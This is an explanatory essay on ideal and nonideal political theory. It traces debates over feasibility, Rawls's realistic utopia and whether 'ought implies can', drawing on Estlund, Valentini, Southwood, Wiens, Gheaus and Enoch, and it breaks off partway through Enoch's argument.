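# Must an Ideal Be Achievable? Feasibility, Ideal Theory and the Choice of a Benchmark for the Long-Term Future

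## What is the dispute between ideal and nonideal theory?

Ideal theory is the part of political philosophy that sets out what a fully just or good society would be like, often assuming that everyone complies with its principles. Nonideal theory deals with what to do when people do not comply or when conditions are too harsh for just institutions. Philosophers disagree about how much work on actual injustice depends on a picture of the ideal. They also disagree about whether a standard of justice must be one that people could meet, or even one that they are likely to meet.

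The modern dispute began with responses to the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002). It grew quickly from the mid-2000s, when a number of writers complained that theory in Rawls's style was detached from politics and could not guide anyone. Other critics objected, conversely, that Rawls had built too many facts about human selfishness into his account of justice.

### Rawls's two assumptions

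Rawls introduced the distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which defends principles for a society's main institutions. He worked out these principles for a society that meets two conditions, which Laura Valentini summarises in her 2012 survey *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*. First, everyone in the society does what justice demands of them, which philosophers call full compliance. Second, its circumstances are favourable, meaning that it has developed far enough, economically and socially, to make justice achievable. A theory that drops either condition is nonideal, so the label covers some quite different problems, such as how a rich democracy should treat citizens who break just laws and what a government owes its people when it cannot yet afford courts.

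Rawls conceded that the problems of nonideal theory are more pressing, but he gave most of his attention to ideal theory because he thought it supplies "the only basis for the systematic grasp" of those problems. Without an account of justice, on this view, people can list what angers them about their society but have no orderly way to tell which items are injustices. Laurence (2023), in *Justice in Theory and Practice*, explains that Rawls also saw a just society as the long-range goal of political action, and nonideal theory as the search for routes towards it that are morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work. A goal has to be within reach, so Rawls confined the ideal to what human beings could live up to, and later called it a "realistic utopia".

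### One name, several disputes

Valentini found that philosophers use "ideal" and "nonideal" for three separate contrasts, and often talk at cross purposes as a result. An example helps to keep the contrasts apart. It comes from the philosopher David Estlund's *Utopophobia* (2014), his word for an unreasonable fear of utopian thinking. Suppose a rule forbids nepotism, the favouring of relatives, in government hiring. An official needs no rare talent or heroic will to obey it. All officials could obey it together, since one official's honesty doesn't hinder another's, but nobody expects that they all will.

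The contrast between full and partial compliance is closest to Rawls's own definition. A theorist who assumes full compliance asks which hiring rules would be right for officials who all follow them. Under partial compliance, the question is what an honest official should do when a colleague has appointed a cousin. Rawls's critics grant that ideal theory can identify the appointment as a wrong, but they doubt that the honest official can use it to decide how to respond.

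Drawing on David Miller, Valentini considers whether people whose neighbours shirk should do exactly their fair share, or more, or less. Her cases suggest different answers. A very rich woman gives the amount that would end poverty in her country if everyone else gave their share too. The others don't, and many people would think that she should give more, since she could give far more at little cost to herself. A man campaigns for reform five hours a week, which is his fair share. The movement has too few campaigners, but longer hours from the existing ones would not help much, so it is unclear that he has to do more. Another man knows that a large protest would keep an activist out of prison, but nobody else intends to come, and by protesting alone he would earn hostility and change nothing. Valentini doubts that a single principle fits all of these cases. She suggests that people should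 do what is reasonably within their power, but admits that philosophers still have to work out what "reasonably" means.

Utopian and realistic theorists disagree about feasibility, specifically whether limits on what people can or will do should shape principles of justice, and if so which limits. G. A. Cohen, at the utopian end, held that the most basic principles depend on no facts. Rawls assumed moderate scarcity and limited altruism, but not unjust conduct. Political realists such as Bernard Williams and Raymond Geuss want theorists to start from many more facts about actual politics, including existing power, and some rank peace and order ahead of justice. In the hiring case, the disagreement is over whether officials' predictable favouritism counts against the rule.

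Valentini thinks principles of justice can take account of too few facts or too many. Principles that leave out too many may fit a situation that nobody is in, and people tend to resist demands far above ordinary morality. Principles that build in too many start to look like a defence of the status quo. She sympathises with the political theorist Joseph Carens's view that the right amount of realism depends on the purpose. Someone measuring how far a society falls short of justice should not build unjust conduct into the standard, while someone designing a policy for next year should allow for it. On her reading, realists and followers of Rawls are mostly answering different questions. That explains much of the dispute, though probably not all of it, because some disagree directly about whether justice can ever demand what people will predictably refuse to do.

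The remaining contrast, between end-state and transitional theory, is about which to do first. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) Rawls described nonideal theory as the study of how to reach a long-term goal, usually by gradual steps, and inferred that theorists must specify the goal first. The economist Amartya Sen replied that people can rank the available reforms without any picture of perfect justice. On this view, reformers can tell that open examinations are better than patronage without first describing a civil service free of nepotism.

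A theory can be ideal in one of these senses and nonideal in another. A plan for a civil service with auditors, appeals and penalties describes an end state, but its designer assumes that some officials will cheat. A philosopher who asks what honest officials should do among dishonest ones is working on partial compliance, but may still hold the dishonest ones to a standard they will never meet. So a critic can refute "ideal theory" in one sense without refuting it in the others.

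### Truth, usefulness and goals

People who object that a standard is unrealistic may mean any of several things. If the standard is that officials must avoid nepotism, they may mean that officials have no such duty, that knowing about the duty does nobody any good, or that a government would be foolish to adopt "no nepotism anywhere" as its target. Estlund's main point in *Utopophobia* is that these complaints need separate arguments, and that a good case for one often doesn't support another.

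The chance of success matters when a government chooses a target, because a failed attempt costs money and may do harm. A ministry that spent its whole budget trying to eliminate every case of nepotism would have chosen badly. But the poor odds of ending nepotism do not show that officials who appoint their nephews are doing nothing wrong. Estlund compares this to the principle that people should not lie except in special circumstances. Probably nobody lives up to that principle, whatever the exceptions are, but moral philosophers do not withdraw it for that reason. He finds it puzzling that anyone would treat political principles differently.

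A standard can also be true without being useful. A telephone book contains many truths of little importance, as Estlund remarks, so showing that a standard is correct does not show that it is worth anyone's time. In *The Prince*, Machiavelli set out to write something useful and dismissed writers who describe republics that nobody has ever seen. But he allowed in the same passage that how people live is very far from how they ought to live. Estlund points out that in saying this, Machiavelli already distinguished the useful from the truth about how to live.

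Assuming full compliance is also different from demanding it, though the phrase "ideal theory" tends to hide the difference. One theorist says that if all officials were honest, the civil service would need no inspectors. This claim describes an imaginary civil service and settles little about the real one. Another says that officials have a duty to be honest, whether or not they actually are. The second theorist makes no false assumption about officials' behavior, and can call the actual civil service unjust because of it. Estlund defends unconditional claims of this kind. The familiar objection that ideal theorists reason from fictions does not apply to them.

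"Ought implies can" is the widely supported principle that an agent has a duty to do something only if the agent is able to do it. The principle limits which standards can be true, and even Estlund grants it for the sake of argument. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, distinguishes "can't" from "won't" and holds that inability cancels a duty but mere unwillingness does not. The hiring rule passes this test because it applies to the officials, who are able to obey it. Perhaps no minister, court or party could ever get every official to comply, in which case nobody has a duty to bring about universal compliance, but the rule does not impose that duty on anyone.

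"Ought implies can" also applies more narrowly than its critics and defenders sometimes suppose. In *On the Messy "Utopophobia vs Factophobia" Controversy* (2017), Valentini distinguishes normative theories, which contain claims about what agents ought to do, from evaluative theories, which contain judgements that things are just or unjust, good or bad. The principle constrains only normative theories. A theorist can therefore judge that a society without crime would be better than any existing one, even though it would be a mistake to tell every state to eliminate crime, since no state has the power to do so. Laurence is wary of separating evaluation from action this sharply where justice is concerned. He argues that to call an institution unjust is to criticise it and call for change, and that nobody has a grievance when others fail to do what they manifestly cannot.

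### Benchmarks and the present state of the debate

This matters largely because people use standards of justice as benchmarks for measuring how far a society falls short. In Valentini's example, ideal justice demands that the wealthy give 60% of their income to the poor, while a theorist who treats the selfishness of the wealthy as a fixed fact asks them for only 1%. A country whose rich give 1% looks fully just by the lower standard and deeply unjust by the higher one. The choice of standard can also have practical effects. Laurence thinks we need some threshold of justice to judge how severe an injustice is, and those judgements bear on what victims may do to resist it.

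Laurence sorts the current positions by two questions: whether theories of justice exist to guide political action, and whether thinking about a just society plays an important part in them. Rawls answered yes to both, and so does Laurence. Sen and other "anti-utopians" want guidance for action but see little need for a picture of a just society. Cohen and Estlund deny that a theory of justice must guide political action. Laurence's grouping is helpful, but it sorts people by overall outlook, and a reader could accept one of Estlund's arguments while siding with Sen on how to choose reforms.

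David Wiens, a political philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, recommends separating the questions in this way. In a 2025 survey for *Philosophy Compass*, he observes that earlier surveys exposed the many meanings of "ideal theory" but did not make it easy to see what is at stake or how to make progress. He describes the debates as modular, meaning that philosophers should analyse the issues separately and can then combine the results in different ways, depending on what they want a theory for. He proposes dividing the subject into tasks and tools. For each core task of political theory, one can ask whether theorists should approach it with an idealistic orientation. A separate question is how to use one familiar tool, the imagined society with idealised features, which Wiens calls an "idealistic model scenario". On this approach, theorists should choose their tools by how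 well they work for the task.

In the hiring case, an imagined ministry in which nobody favours a relative might be useful for judging how much wrongdoing a real ministry contains but a poor guide to how many inspectors to employ next year. Wiens's pluralism allows that a tool may suit some purposes and not others, and he himself doubts one popular use of this one. In a book also published in 2025, he argues that models of idealistic societies cannot show people how things should be or where to go, but can sharpen the concepts they use to explain and evaluate politics.

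## What does Rawls's realistic utopia permit and exclude?

Rawls took the idea of a realistic utopia from Rousseau, who opened *The Social Contract* (1762) by promising to look for a legitimate principle of government, "taking men as they are and laws as they might be". In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) takes "men as they are" to mean people's moral and psychological nature and how it works under a given set of institutions, and "laws as they might be" to mean the laws a society ought to have. A theorist who follows this formula can redesign courts, schools and property law as justice requires, but has to show that human beings could live under the result.

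On this reading, people's conduct can change with the institutions they grow up under. Officials who grew up under patronage may readily hire their cousins, but Rawls would ask how officials would behave if they had grown up under fair hiring rules. He assumes that people who grow up under just institutions will come to support them, and this is all he means by saying that human nature is good. He also quotes Rousseau's remark that the limits of the possible are wider than we think, and that our own vices and prejudices shrink them.

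### Human nature and lasting commitment

Rawls builds general facts about human beings into the original position, the thought experiment from which he derives his principles of justice. In it, imagined representatives choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Original Position*, they do not know their own characteristics or circumstances, so they cannot favour themselves, but they know general facts of psychology, economics and biology. They would therefore reject principles that only morally perfect beings could follow. Cohen objected that Rawls mixed justice with facts by relying on such general facts and on moderate scarcity and limited altruism.

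The representatives must also consider what living with their choice would be like. *Strains of commitment* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) explains that they choose permanently, on behalf of people who will spend their whole lives in the resulting society. Suppose a principle allowed a government to keep a small group poor because this made everyone else richer. The group's members could hardly stay loyal to that principle for life, and anyone who agreed to it knowing this would be agreeing in bad faith. Rawls calls such burdens the strains of commitment and rejects principles that make them excessive.

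Rawls has in mind people who see society as a fair system of cooperation among free and equal citizens, so disliking a principle is not enough to veto it. A very rich man might find it a strain to pay any tax at all, but his refusal does not count if it comes from indifference to fairness. It is harder to say how much strain is too much. Someone who thinks people can bear a great deal for the sake of justice will get a more demanding ideal from the same test.

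Excessive strains also undermine what Rawls calls "stability for the right reasons". A society has this when its institutions last because citizens act from a sense of justice acquired by growing up under those institutions. Mandle and Reidy add that a society whose principles are too burdensome would have to rely on coercion, false beliefs and alienation to survive. Rawls also excludes the *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of forces behind it. Two churches that tolerate each other because neither can win have such a truce, and either may break it if it grows stronger.

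Such truces are possible, since Europeans lived under them after the Reformation. Rawls excludes them because he wants citizens to support their institutions for moral reasons. So stability for the right reasons, which he lists among the conditions for being *realistic*, is partly a moral demand, and it makes his ideal harder to reach. But he says that many citizens can lapse occasionally, provided that enough others behave well to outweigh them.

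Rawls's remaining condition for realism is that officials and citizens must be able to apply the principles. He therefore measures people's shares in "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, which others can observe. Sen preferred to look at what people are actually able to do and be with their resources. Rawls grants that these abilities matter more fundamentally, but thinks a government could never gather enough information to distribute them directly, so he uses primary goods as a public standard of justice that stands in for them.

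### Why disagreement is permanent

The most important limit in Rawls's later writing is reasonable pluralism, the lasting disagreement about religion, morality and the meaning of life that free institutions produce. He calls a general outlook on such matters a "comprehensive doctrine". Rawls (1987) argues in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* that the diversity of these doctrines is a permanent feature of modern democracies and may increase. People who can read, argue and worship as they like will reach different conclusions. A government could keep them all agreed on one doctrine only by oppressive force. In *The Law of Peoples*, he cites the Inquisition and the 1572 massacre of French Protestants as examples of what the pursuit of religious unity has involved.

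Rawls claims that a society cannot be both free and united around one religion or philosophy. He does not need to deny that a society without freedom could be united in this way. Since a just society has to be free, his claim excludes a Catholic or a Marxist society, and also one that rests on the liberal philosophies of Immanuel Kant or John Stuart Mill. Kant based free institutions on an ideal of autonomy and Mill on an ideal of individuality, and many citizens of a democracy accept neither.

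Rawls argues that a believer who still thinks the world would be happier if everyone shared her faith should compare pluralism with the alternatives that societies could actually have. If agreement is possible only through persecution, a society of many faiths is more just and free, and she has no reason to regret it. He cites James Madison's argument that where there are many sects, no single one can form a majority and oppress the rest. On this view, disagreement is the normal result of people reasoning freely, and it also helps to protect their freedom to do so.

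Rawls calls these facts near-truisms that people can confirm from history and political experience, without any special social theory. History supports the claim that enforcing unity takes a good deal of cruelty. It is weaker evidence that free people will *never* converge on one outlook, because a few centuries of mostly Western experience cannot show that disagreement is permanent. But Rawls could rely on the weaker claim that a constitution that depends on everyone eventually agreeing about religion is a bad bet, even if such agreement is possible.

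Rawls proposes that a society whose citizens hold different doctrines can be held together by an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same political principles for different reasons. One citizen might support freedom of conscience because she believes that faith has to be free, and another because he values autonomy. Critics called this utopian, and Rawls replied by describing how a truce could grow into a consensus over generations. Exhausted groups first accept liberal rules to end a civil war. The rules take basic rights off the political agenda, so nobody has to fear losing them to a hostile majority. Citizens get used to compromising and to arguing in terms that others accept. Most people's doctrines are loose enough that they can come to value the rules without working out how the two fit together, and those who later notice a conflict may well revise their doctrine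 and keep the rules.

Rawls presents this route from a truce to real agreement as a conjecture, and models its first stage on the slow acceptance of religious toleration. The conjecture is an answer to people who see no such route, but it doesn't indicate how many societies would complete it. Rawls also admits that the doctrines people hold at a given time often make a consensus impossible until those doctrines change.

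### What the limits leave open

Rawls denies that the actual world fixes the limits of the possible, because people can change their institutions and much else. He accepts that theorists must therefore rely on "conjecture and speculation" about what could exist. His best example is religious division. Until the end of the seventeenth century or later, most people thought it was disastrous for a state, and only the experience of divided societies that held together showed otherwise. A careful observer in 1600 might therefore have ruled out most present-day democracies as unrealistic.

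He uses this freedom boldly in international affairs. In his "Society of Peoples", liberal democracies and "decent" nonliberal nations follow common principles in dealing with each other. Decent nations respect human rights and consult their members but need not be democracies. He expects the members of this society to have no reason to fight one another, because they would not want to seize territory or spread a religion by force. They could ban nuclear weapons among themselves, though they would keep some while aggressive states remained outside. Persecution, political oppression and famine would no longer drive people from their homes. He expects this because he believes that the great evils of history follow from political injustice and will eventually disappear once just, or at least decent, institutions are in place.

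Rawls's aim would be complete when every society had a liberal or decent government, "however unlikely that may be". So he does not drop a goal merely because it is unlikely, but he does want good reasons to think that it could come about at some time. Estlund asks for less, since he denies that likelihood limits what justice requires.

The realistic utopia also permits a lot of unhappiness. Rawls says many of its members might suffer misfortune and anguish or feel spiritually empty. Religious and secular "fundamentalists" would find such a society a nightmare. Just institutions secure people's rights and enough means to use them, and leave spiritual questions to each citizen. So a society could meet this standard in full while many of its members' lives went badly. Someone who wanted a benchmark for how good a society could be, as opposed to how just, would need another one.

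### Does hope need a possible ideal?

Rawls wants the ideal to be possible both so that political action can reach it and because he thinks believing it is possible affects people's attitudes. He holds that as long as people have good reason to believe a just order is possible, they can reasonably hope that someone will achieve it, and can do something towards it themselves. He thinks this belief is enough to keep them from resignation and cynicism, whether or not they succeed. He considers the objection that such hopes are a fantasy after Auschwitz. He does not deny that something like the Holocaust could happen again, but argues that giving up hope because of great evils would hand the wrongdoers a further victory.

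People's need for hope is not evidence that a just society is possible. Rawls has to show that separately, and he tries to do so by citing the history of toleration and the observation that established democracies do not go to war with one another.

In *What "realistic utopias" are — and aren't* (2016), the American political theorist William Galston agrees with Rawls that political theory should guide action and should therefore ask only for what is possible, by a standard of possibility that suits politics. But he argues that people should not expect a reasonably just society as Rawls understands it, because human beings vary in their capacity for morality and justice. He also argues that they don't need such a society to be possible in order to avoid cynicism. He thinks there is a principled path between utopian aspiration and a complacency that blocks achievable progress.

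Rawls can accept some of this variation, since he already allows for many citizens who lapse. The objection succeeds only if people with a weak sense of justice would be numerous or powerful enough to corrupt just institutions, and if growing up under those institutions would not change these people. These are empirical questions, and neither Rawls's hopeful assumption about upbringing nor Galston's remark about variation settles them. Galston's conclusion is about what to expect, whereas Rawls says only that a just society *can* exist somewhere and at some time, and denies having shown that it will.

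Galston's argument about hope is stronger than Rawls's. Rawls says that believing a just society is possible is enough to prevent cynicism, but that doesn't show the belief is necessary. People campaign against corruption without believing that a perfectly clean government is possible, because less corruption is worth having. Rawls ends his book with Kant's question whether human life on earth would be worthwhile without justice, but he raises it for the case in which a just world is impossible and people are "largely amoral". If people vary as Galston says, many of them are not amoral at all. Rawls may still be right that someone who thinks justice impossible will take part in politics in a different spirit, but he offers little evidence for this.

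### The realists' starting point

Some critics object to Rawls's starting point more than to his optimism. In *Realism in political theory* (2010), Galston groups together many dissenters, including Williams and Geuss, who reject what they see as the moralism and legalism of American liberal theory. The realists he describes think that calm is fleeting, that conflict can always return, and that longing for a world beyond politics is at best a distraction.

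Realists think that theorists should study politics before they settle on any principles of justice, whereas many nonideal theorists take such principles as given and ask how to apply them in bad conditions. *Feasibility beyond Non-ideal Theory* (Cozzaglio and Favara 2021) argues that the realist demand is different from a request for more practicable proposals, and cites Geuss among those who have corrected the confusion between the two. A principle worked out without studying politics might be easy to apply and still be irrelevant or dangerous.

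For Williams, the first political task is to create a legitimate order out of conflict. People need politics because they cannot agree on which values should govern them, and better arguments will not remove the disagreement. Losing a vote in a legislature does not show that the losing side was morally wrong. Any order will therefore coerce some people who never accepted its principles, and a theorist who begins with justice may neglect the question of what makes that coercion legitimate.

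A follower of Rawls can reply that Rawls too begins from conflict. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he lists the problem of order first among the tasks of political philosophy, and his examples are the wars of religion and Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, written during the English civil war. In *The Law of Peoples*, he says that no argument will convince everyone, and that peoples with irreconcilable aims may end up at war, as the American North and South did. The political theorist Enzo Rossi calls it debatable whether Rawls derived his political principles from a prior moral theory, which is the method realists object to.

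The reply can go further, because Williams asks for a *legitimate* order, and people need some standard to tell legitimacy from successful domination. Rawls made a similar point against E. H. Carr, a writer on international relations who criticised the utopian thinking behind interwar British and French policy. Carr treated reasonable political opinion as a compromise between power and morality. Rawls objected that unless justice limits power, power will determine the compromise.

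Cozzaglio and Favara propose a realist standard of feasibility, under which a political arrangement is feasible only if people can make sense of it as politics, recognise it as authoritative in their own context, and contest it. They think this leaves room for utopian demands. Galston himself described the art of reform as finding "the outer perimeter of the desirable possible", which is very close to Rawls's idea of probing the limits of practicable politics.

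The remaining disagreement is largely about people who reject liberal terms altogether. Rawls says that political liberalism does not engage with those who want to impose the whole truth through politics, and that the principles of justice determine how far a society should tolerate them. For a realist, these people are the main problem, because a government has to rule them too and they will not accept Rawls's reasons for its authority. Rawls admits that they could not be reconciled to his society. The society could still be possible and just if there were not too many of them, but even a realistic utopia would have to coerce some people on grounds they reject.

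## Can a duty hold if it cannot be met, or never will be?

People who dismiss a political demand as unrealistic may mean that nobody could meet it, or only that nobody will. For example, no health minister could cure every disease within a week, but every taxpayer could file an honest return, even though many won't. Rawls required that his ideal be possible, but not that it be likely. Other philosophers dispute whether inability cancels a duty, whether unlikelihood does too, and what everyone else should do when some people predictably refuse to do their part.

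### When people are unable

"Ought implies can" is a principle about a particular agent at a particular time. As Nicholas Southwood states it in *“The Thing To Do” Implies “Can”*, if an agent ought, at a given time, to do something, then the agent can do it at that time. A bystander who cannot swim therefore has no duty to swim to a drowning child, even if a strong swimmer could reach the child, and someone who loses the ability to do something may also lose the duty to do it. The principle does not imply that people have a duty to do everything they are able to do.

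The best-known counterexamples to the principle that "ought" implies "can" involve people who make themselves unable to do their duty. Suppose a man borrows a friend's first edition of Newton's *Principia* and burns it out of spite. He can no longer return it, so by the principle he no longer has a duty to return it. He seems to have escaped the duty by deliberately making it impossible to meet.

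A defender can reply that the man's duty changed when he lit the fire. Until then he could return the book, and he did wrong by destroying it. Now he owes his friend an apology and compensation. This reply explains why he is to blame, but many people will feel that he still ought to give the book back. Southwood suspects that the many attempts to reinterpret the principle either fail to answer the complaint or give up too much of the original idea.

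Bad character raises a similar difficulty. In *Does “Ought” Imply “Feasible”?*, Southwood imagines a materialistic country called Pecunia, where progressive taxation could modestly improve the lives of the poor if the middle class kept working as hard for less money. Most of the middle class cannot bring themselves to do so. If this cancels their duty, it does so because of their own greed. But this inability is unusual because they would succeed if they tried, and philosophers disagree about whether an incapacity of will limits what justice requires at all.

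Moral dilemmas also challenge the principle. Suppose a nurse has promised each of two patients to sit with them when they die, and both are dying tonight in different hospitals. She can keep either promise, but not both. Yet if she ought to keep each one, it seems that she ought to keep both. A defender might say that one of the promises no longer binds her, or that two duties do not always create a duty to do both things. Neither reply is absurd, but the nurse may well feel that she has wronged the patient she did not sit with.

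Southwood thinks people have two conflicting reactions to such cases. Insisting on a duty that nobody can carry out seems like wishful thinking, but withdrawing it seems too lenient, especially towards people who caused their own inability. Southwood argues in *The feasibility issue* that both reactions can be right, because people use "ought" both to decide what to do and to hold one another to account. A finance minister drafting next year's budget in Pecunia cannot count on hard work that nobody will supply, but a critic can still condemn the middle class for withholding it.

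Southwood proposes a principle about decisions to which the burned book is not a counterexample. He first distinguishes deciding what to do from judging what one ought to do. A man may conclude that he ought not to eat a sixth pain au chocolat and still have to decide whether to eat it. Southwood then argues that a decision to do something can be correct only if it was correct to ask whether to do it, and that asking is correct only if one can do it. Someone who speaks no Russian makes a mistake if he asks himself whether to discuss Dostoyevsky in Russian with his neighbour, and so does a wedding guest who asks himself whether to attend after storms have grounded every flight. (A guest who has not heard about the storms can sensibly wonder whether to go, so "correct" must mean correct given the facts.) It follows that nothing is "the thing to do" unless the agent can do it.

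On this principle, returning the *Principia* is not the thing to do, but saying so doesn't excuse the man who burned it. If "you ought to do this" always implies "this is the thing to do", then "ought implies can" follows from the principle. If not, the principle may still explain why so many people have mistakenly accepted "ought implies can".

### Injustice that nobody can remedy

The political philosopher Anca Gheaus goes further and denies that feasibility limits justice at all. In *The Feasibility Constraint on the Concept of Justice* (2013), she argues that a situation can be unjust even if nobody can put it right. One of her examples is an unavoidable natural disaster. Its victims end up much worse off than others through no fault of their own, which is enough to make their situation unjust according to luck egalitarianism. She accepts that there can therefore be injustice without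 perpetrators.

Gheaus's argument relies on the distinction, which Valentini also draws, between judging a state of affairs unjust and claiming that somebody ought to put it right. The phrase "justice requires" can express either. Gheaus also thinks it is useful to call irremediable situations unjust. People never know for certain what they could achieve together, so a standard beyond their present reach gives them something to aspire to. She proposes a duty to *try to make it possible* for others, or for our future selves, to bring justice about.

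Wiens (2013), in *‘Going Evaluative’ To Save Justice From Feasibility*, calls this a Pyrrhic victory. Feasibility does not limit justice if "justice" only describes desirable states of affairs, but then a claim about justice no longer implies that anyone should do anything. Any claim that does imply this is limited by what people can do. He adds that supporters of a feasibility requirement can agree that the disaster's victims suffered something deeply unfair, and deny only that anyone has a duty to remedy it.

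Wiens is not persuaded by the duty to make justice possible either, since even a duty to try requires that people can try. Gheaus counts a goal as infeasible when people lack reasonable confidence at present that they could reach it. On that definition, they may well have duties to pursue infeasible goals. But Wiens thinks duties depend on what people can in fact do, even if they are unsure what that is. When they are unsure, he thinks they should admit that they do not know what justice demands of them and spend some of their resources on finding out.

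In practice Gheaus and Wiens are quite close. Both deny that anyone has to do the impossible, and both want people to explore the limits of the possible. Gheaus's usage suits someone who wants to record everything that is wrong with the world, including losses that no one could have prevented, but it is less suited to accusing anybody. Southwood's example is the claim that justice requires Australia to close its offshore centres for asylum seekers this week. Even if a week is too short, people who make this claim are holding Australia to account, not just remarking that the world would be more just with the centres closed.

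### Duties to a hopeless cause

A duty to make justice possible for later people does not help in cases where there is no time left to make it possible. In *Devoting Ourselves to the Manifestly Unattainable*, Southwood and Wiens describe a woman whom a repressive regime will stone to death for adultery in twelve hours. The government is determined to show the world its independence, and any attempt to free her would lead to her immediate execution. People abroad know they have no chance of saving her, but many would still feel bound not to give up on her, and would lobby, protest and appeal to the regime.

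If ought implies can, they have no duty to save her. Southwood and Wiens look instead for a duty to *pursue* her rescue, and find that the familiar candidates do not fit:

- A duty to try would be irrational to carry out, because someone who tries to do a thing intends to give herself at least some chance of success, and these people know they have none.
- A duty to get as close as possible to the goal does not apply, because no available outcome is much like saving her. Settling for something less is also a way of giving up.
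- A duty to do one's part in a joint effort usually depends on others doing theirs. The duty not to give up on the woman seems to hold even if nobody else lifts a finger.
- A duty to change the circumstances first, so that rescue becomes possible, fails because nobody can change them in time.

They propose a duty to *devote oneself* to an outcome. People do this when they value the outcome, act because of its value, and choose actions that would help to bring it about if conditions were favourable. The last condition excludes some sincere gestures. A man who values a failing relationship might write a poem about its happier days, knowing that it will only make his partner notice how much has changed. He is honouring the relationship but not devoting himself to repairing it.

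This solution is consistent with "ought implies can", since people can lobby and protest even when they are certain to fail. It relies on a distinction between promoting a value, which means making good outcomes more likely, and honouring it, which means showing that one recognises its importance. Nothing can make the woman's rescue more likely, so honouring is the more natural explanation of why people should protest. A sceptic could answer that people's real duty is to publicise her case and protect the next victim, which might do some good. Southwood and Wiens need the reasons for devotion to be strong enough to create a duty, and those reasons will often compete with reasons to support causes that are not hopeless.

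### When people are able but won't

People could meet most political demands, such as paying their taxes, informing themselves before voting and treating minorities decently. Critics of idealistic theories more often complain that people never will than that they can't. Estlund grants for the sake of argument that people have no duty to do what they can't, but argues that being unlikely to do something doesn't cancel the duty to do it.

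His main example is about himself. The chance that he will dance like a chicken while giving a lecture is extremely close to zero, but the dance would be easy, and it doesn't get harder as it becomes less likely. Whatever is easy for someone is within that person's ability, so people can be able to do things they will almost certainly never do. So even if people have no duty to do what they are unable to do, they may have duties that they are almost certain to neglect.

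He thinks the word "impossible" obscures this. It can mean that someone is unable to do something, which is a claim about ability, or that there is no chance she *will* do it, which is a claim about probability. Sometimes people are unlikely to do a thing because they are unable to, but that has to be shown case by case. Estlund's own test of ability, as Southwood reports it, is whether the person would be likely enough to succeed if she tried and did not give up.

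The chicken dance example shows that being unlikely to do something is different from being unable to do it. This doesn't establish Estlund's full conclusion, because unlikelihood might cancel a duty for some other reason. Estlund replies that there is no such reason, and that anyone who lowers a moral standard because people will find the lower one easier to satisfy is not engaged in moral reasoning at all. Wiens disagrees, arguing that Estlund's account of ability is ambiguous and that, on the most plausible reading, justice is limited by what people are sufficiently likely to be motivated to do. They disagree largely about motivation. When only ordinary reluctance stops people from complying, as with tax evasion, Estlund's position is hard to reject.

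Estlund supports this claim with an argument about realism in general. The most realistic theory would tell people to behave as they already do. Estlund calls this "complacent realism" and expects nobody to defend it. Even a writer who thinks election advertising needs slightly stricter rules has departed from it, and a theorist who took every fact about people's future conduct as settled would have nothing to recommend. So unless people will do everything they should, any theory of what they should do must include some requirements they won't meet. Critics of idealism can still argue about which requirements are correct, but they can't object to a requirement just because people won't meet it.

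Estlund calls a theory "aspirational" if it states what is required of people without lowering the standard to fit their expected bad behaviour, and "concessive" if it says what to do given that they will fall short. For example, an aspirational theorist might hold that a society is not just unless its voters inform themselves, while a concessive theorist would ask how to run elections among voters who don't. Estlund wants both kinds of theory, and theorists can alternate between them. They might concede that people will commit crimes, then ask what a decent prison would require of its guards. If guards will predictably abuse their power, theorists can then ask how to run prisons with guards like that. Estlund warns that even concessive advice may go unheeded, since governments ignore modest proposals too.

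Estlund calls a standard *hopeless* if people could meet it but there is good reason to think they never will. He calls a standard *harsh* if it demands more strain or sacrifice than morality requires, which makes it false by definition, even if people are able to meet it. Critics often accuse utilitarianism of harshness because it seems to require people to give up their own projects and money almost without limit. A hopeless standard may still be true, and meeting it may take very little sacrifice, as with the rule against nepotism.

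Estlund does not say how demanding a standard must be before it is too harsh, so his critics can still argue that some widely refused standards are. When nearly everyone refuses a demand, they may be selfish, or the demand may be too much for an ordinary person with a family and a job. Mass refusal is some evidence that the demand is too much, so a low probability that people will comply can bear indirectly on whether a standard is true. To use this evidence, a critic has to explain what the sacrifice is and why it is excessive, as well as showing that people won't make it.

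### Accepting, performing, building and complying

A concessive recommendation need not contradict the aspirational one, though it can seem to. Estlund explains why with a case from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. A journal asks Professor Procrastinate to review a manuscript, and he has a duty to do it. He declines because he knows that if he accepts, he will put it off and finish very late, if at all, which would be worse for everyone than an immediate refusal. In one way he has done wrong, because he ought to have accepted and reviewed the manuscript on time. But given that he was not going to review it on time, he was right to decline.

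The two judgements are consistent because his duty is to accept *and* review, which does not entail a duty to accept. Estlund's other example is a surgeon who ought to make an incision and sew it up, but ought not to cut if he is not going to sew. The patient may still need both, and a surgeon who does neither has failed the patient.

A society may likewise have a duty to "build and comply", that is, to set up certain institutions and then follow their rules. If its citizens will not comply, it may be wrong to build the institutions. Estlund suggests that a society of much more impartial people might do better without some schemes that compensate victims of injustice, because such schemes can encourage people to think of themselves as victims. A legislator who abolished the schemes in a society of ordinary selfish people, because the ideal society would not have them, could cause a disaster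 by making the change without the impartiality it depends on.

The duty to build good institutions and comply with them still holds. If citizens make good institutions unworkable by ignoring them, that does not show they were free to ignore them. But the duty does not settle what a legislator should do this year, because it covers both building and complying, and the legislator controls only part of that.

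Some people wrongly infer from the fact that nobody could get everyone to comply that they can't all comply. Estlund gives the example of a parent whose teenage son spends so long in front of the mirror that he is late for school most days. The parent has tried everything and cannot get him there on time, but the school requires the son to be on time, and he could easily manage it. Likewise, an official who breaks the hiring rule by appointing his cousin has no excuse, even though a minister who cannot stop every official from favouring relatives does.

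### Other people's failures as facts to plan around

In *Against Utopianism*, the philosopher David Enoch (2018) accepts nearly all of this argument but thinks it misses the main worry about utopian politics. He agrees that "I'm not gonna" is no answer to someone who tells you what you ought to do. But he argues that politics always involves several agents, and that one agent's likely failure can change what *another* agent ought to do.

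He gives Professor Procrastinate an assistant who answers the journal's requests. The professor still ought to accept the manuscript and review it promptly, but the assistant knows that he won't, so she ought to decline. When the professor himself declines, he is making the best of his own bad conduct. The assistant has no bad conduct of her own to make the best of, so her duty does not belong to concessive theory in Estlund's sense, even though it depends on what someone else will do.

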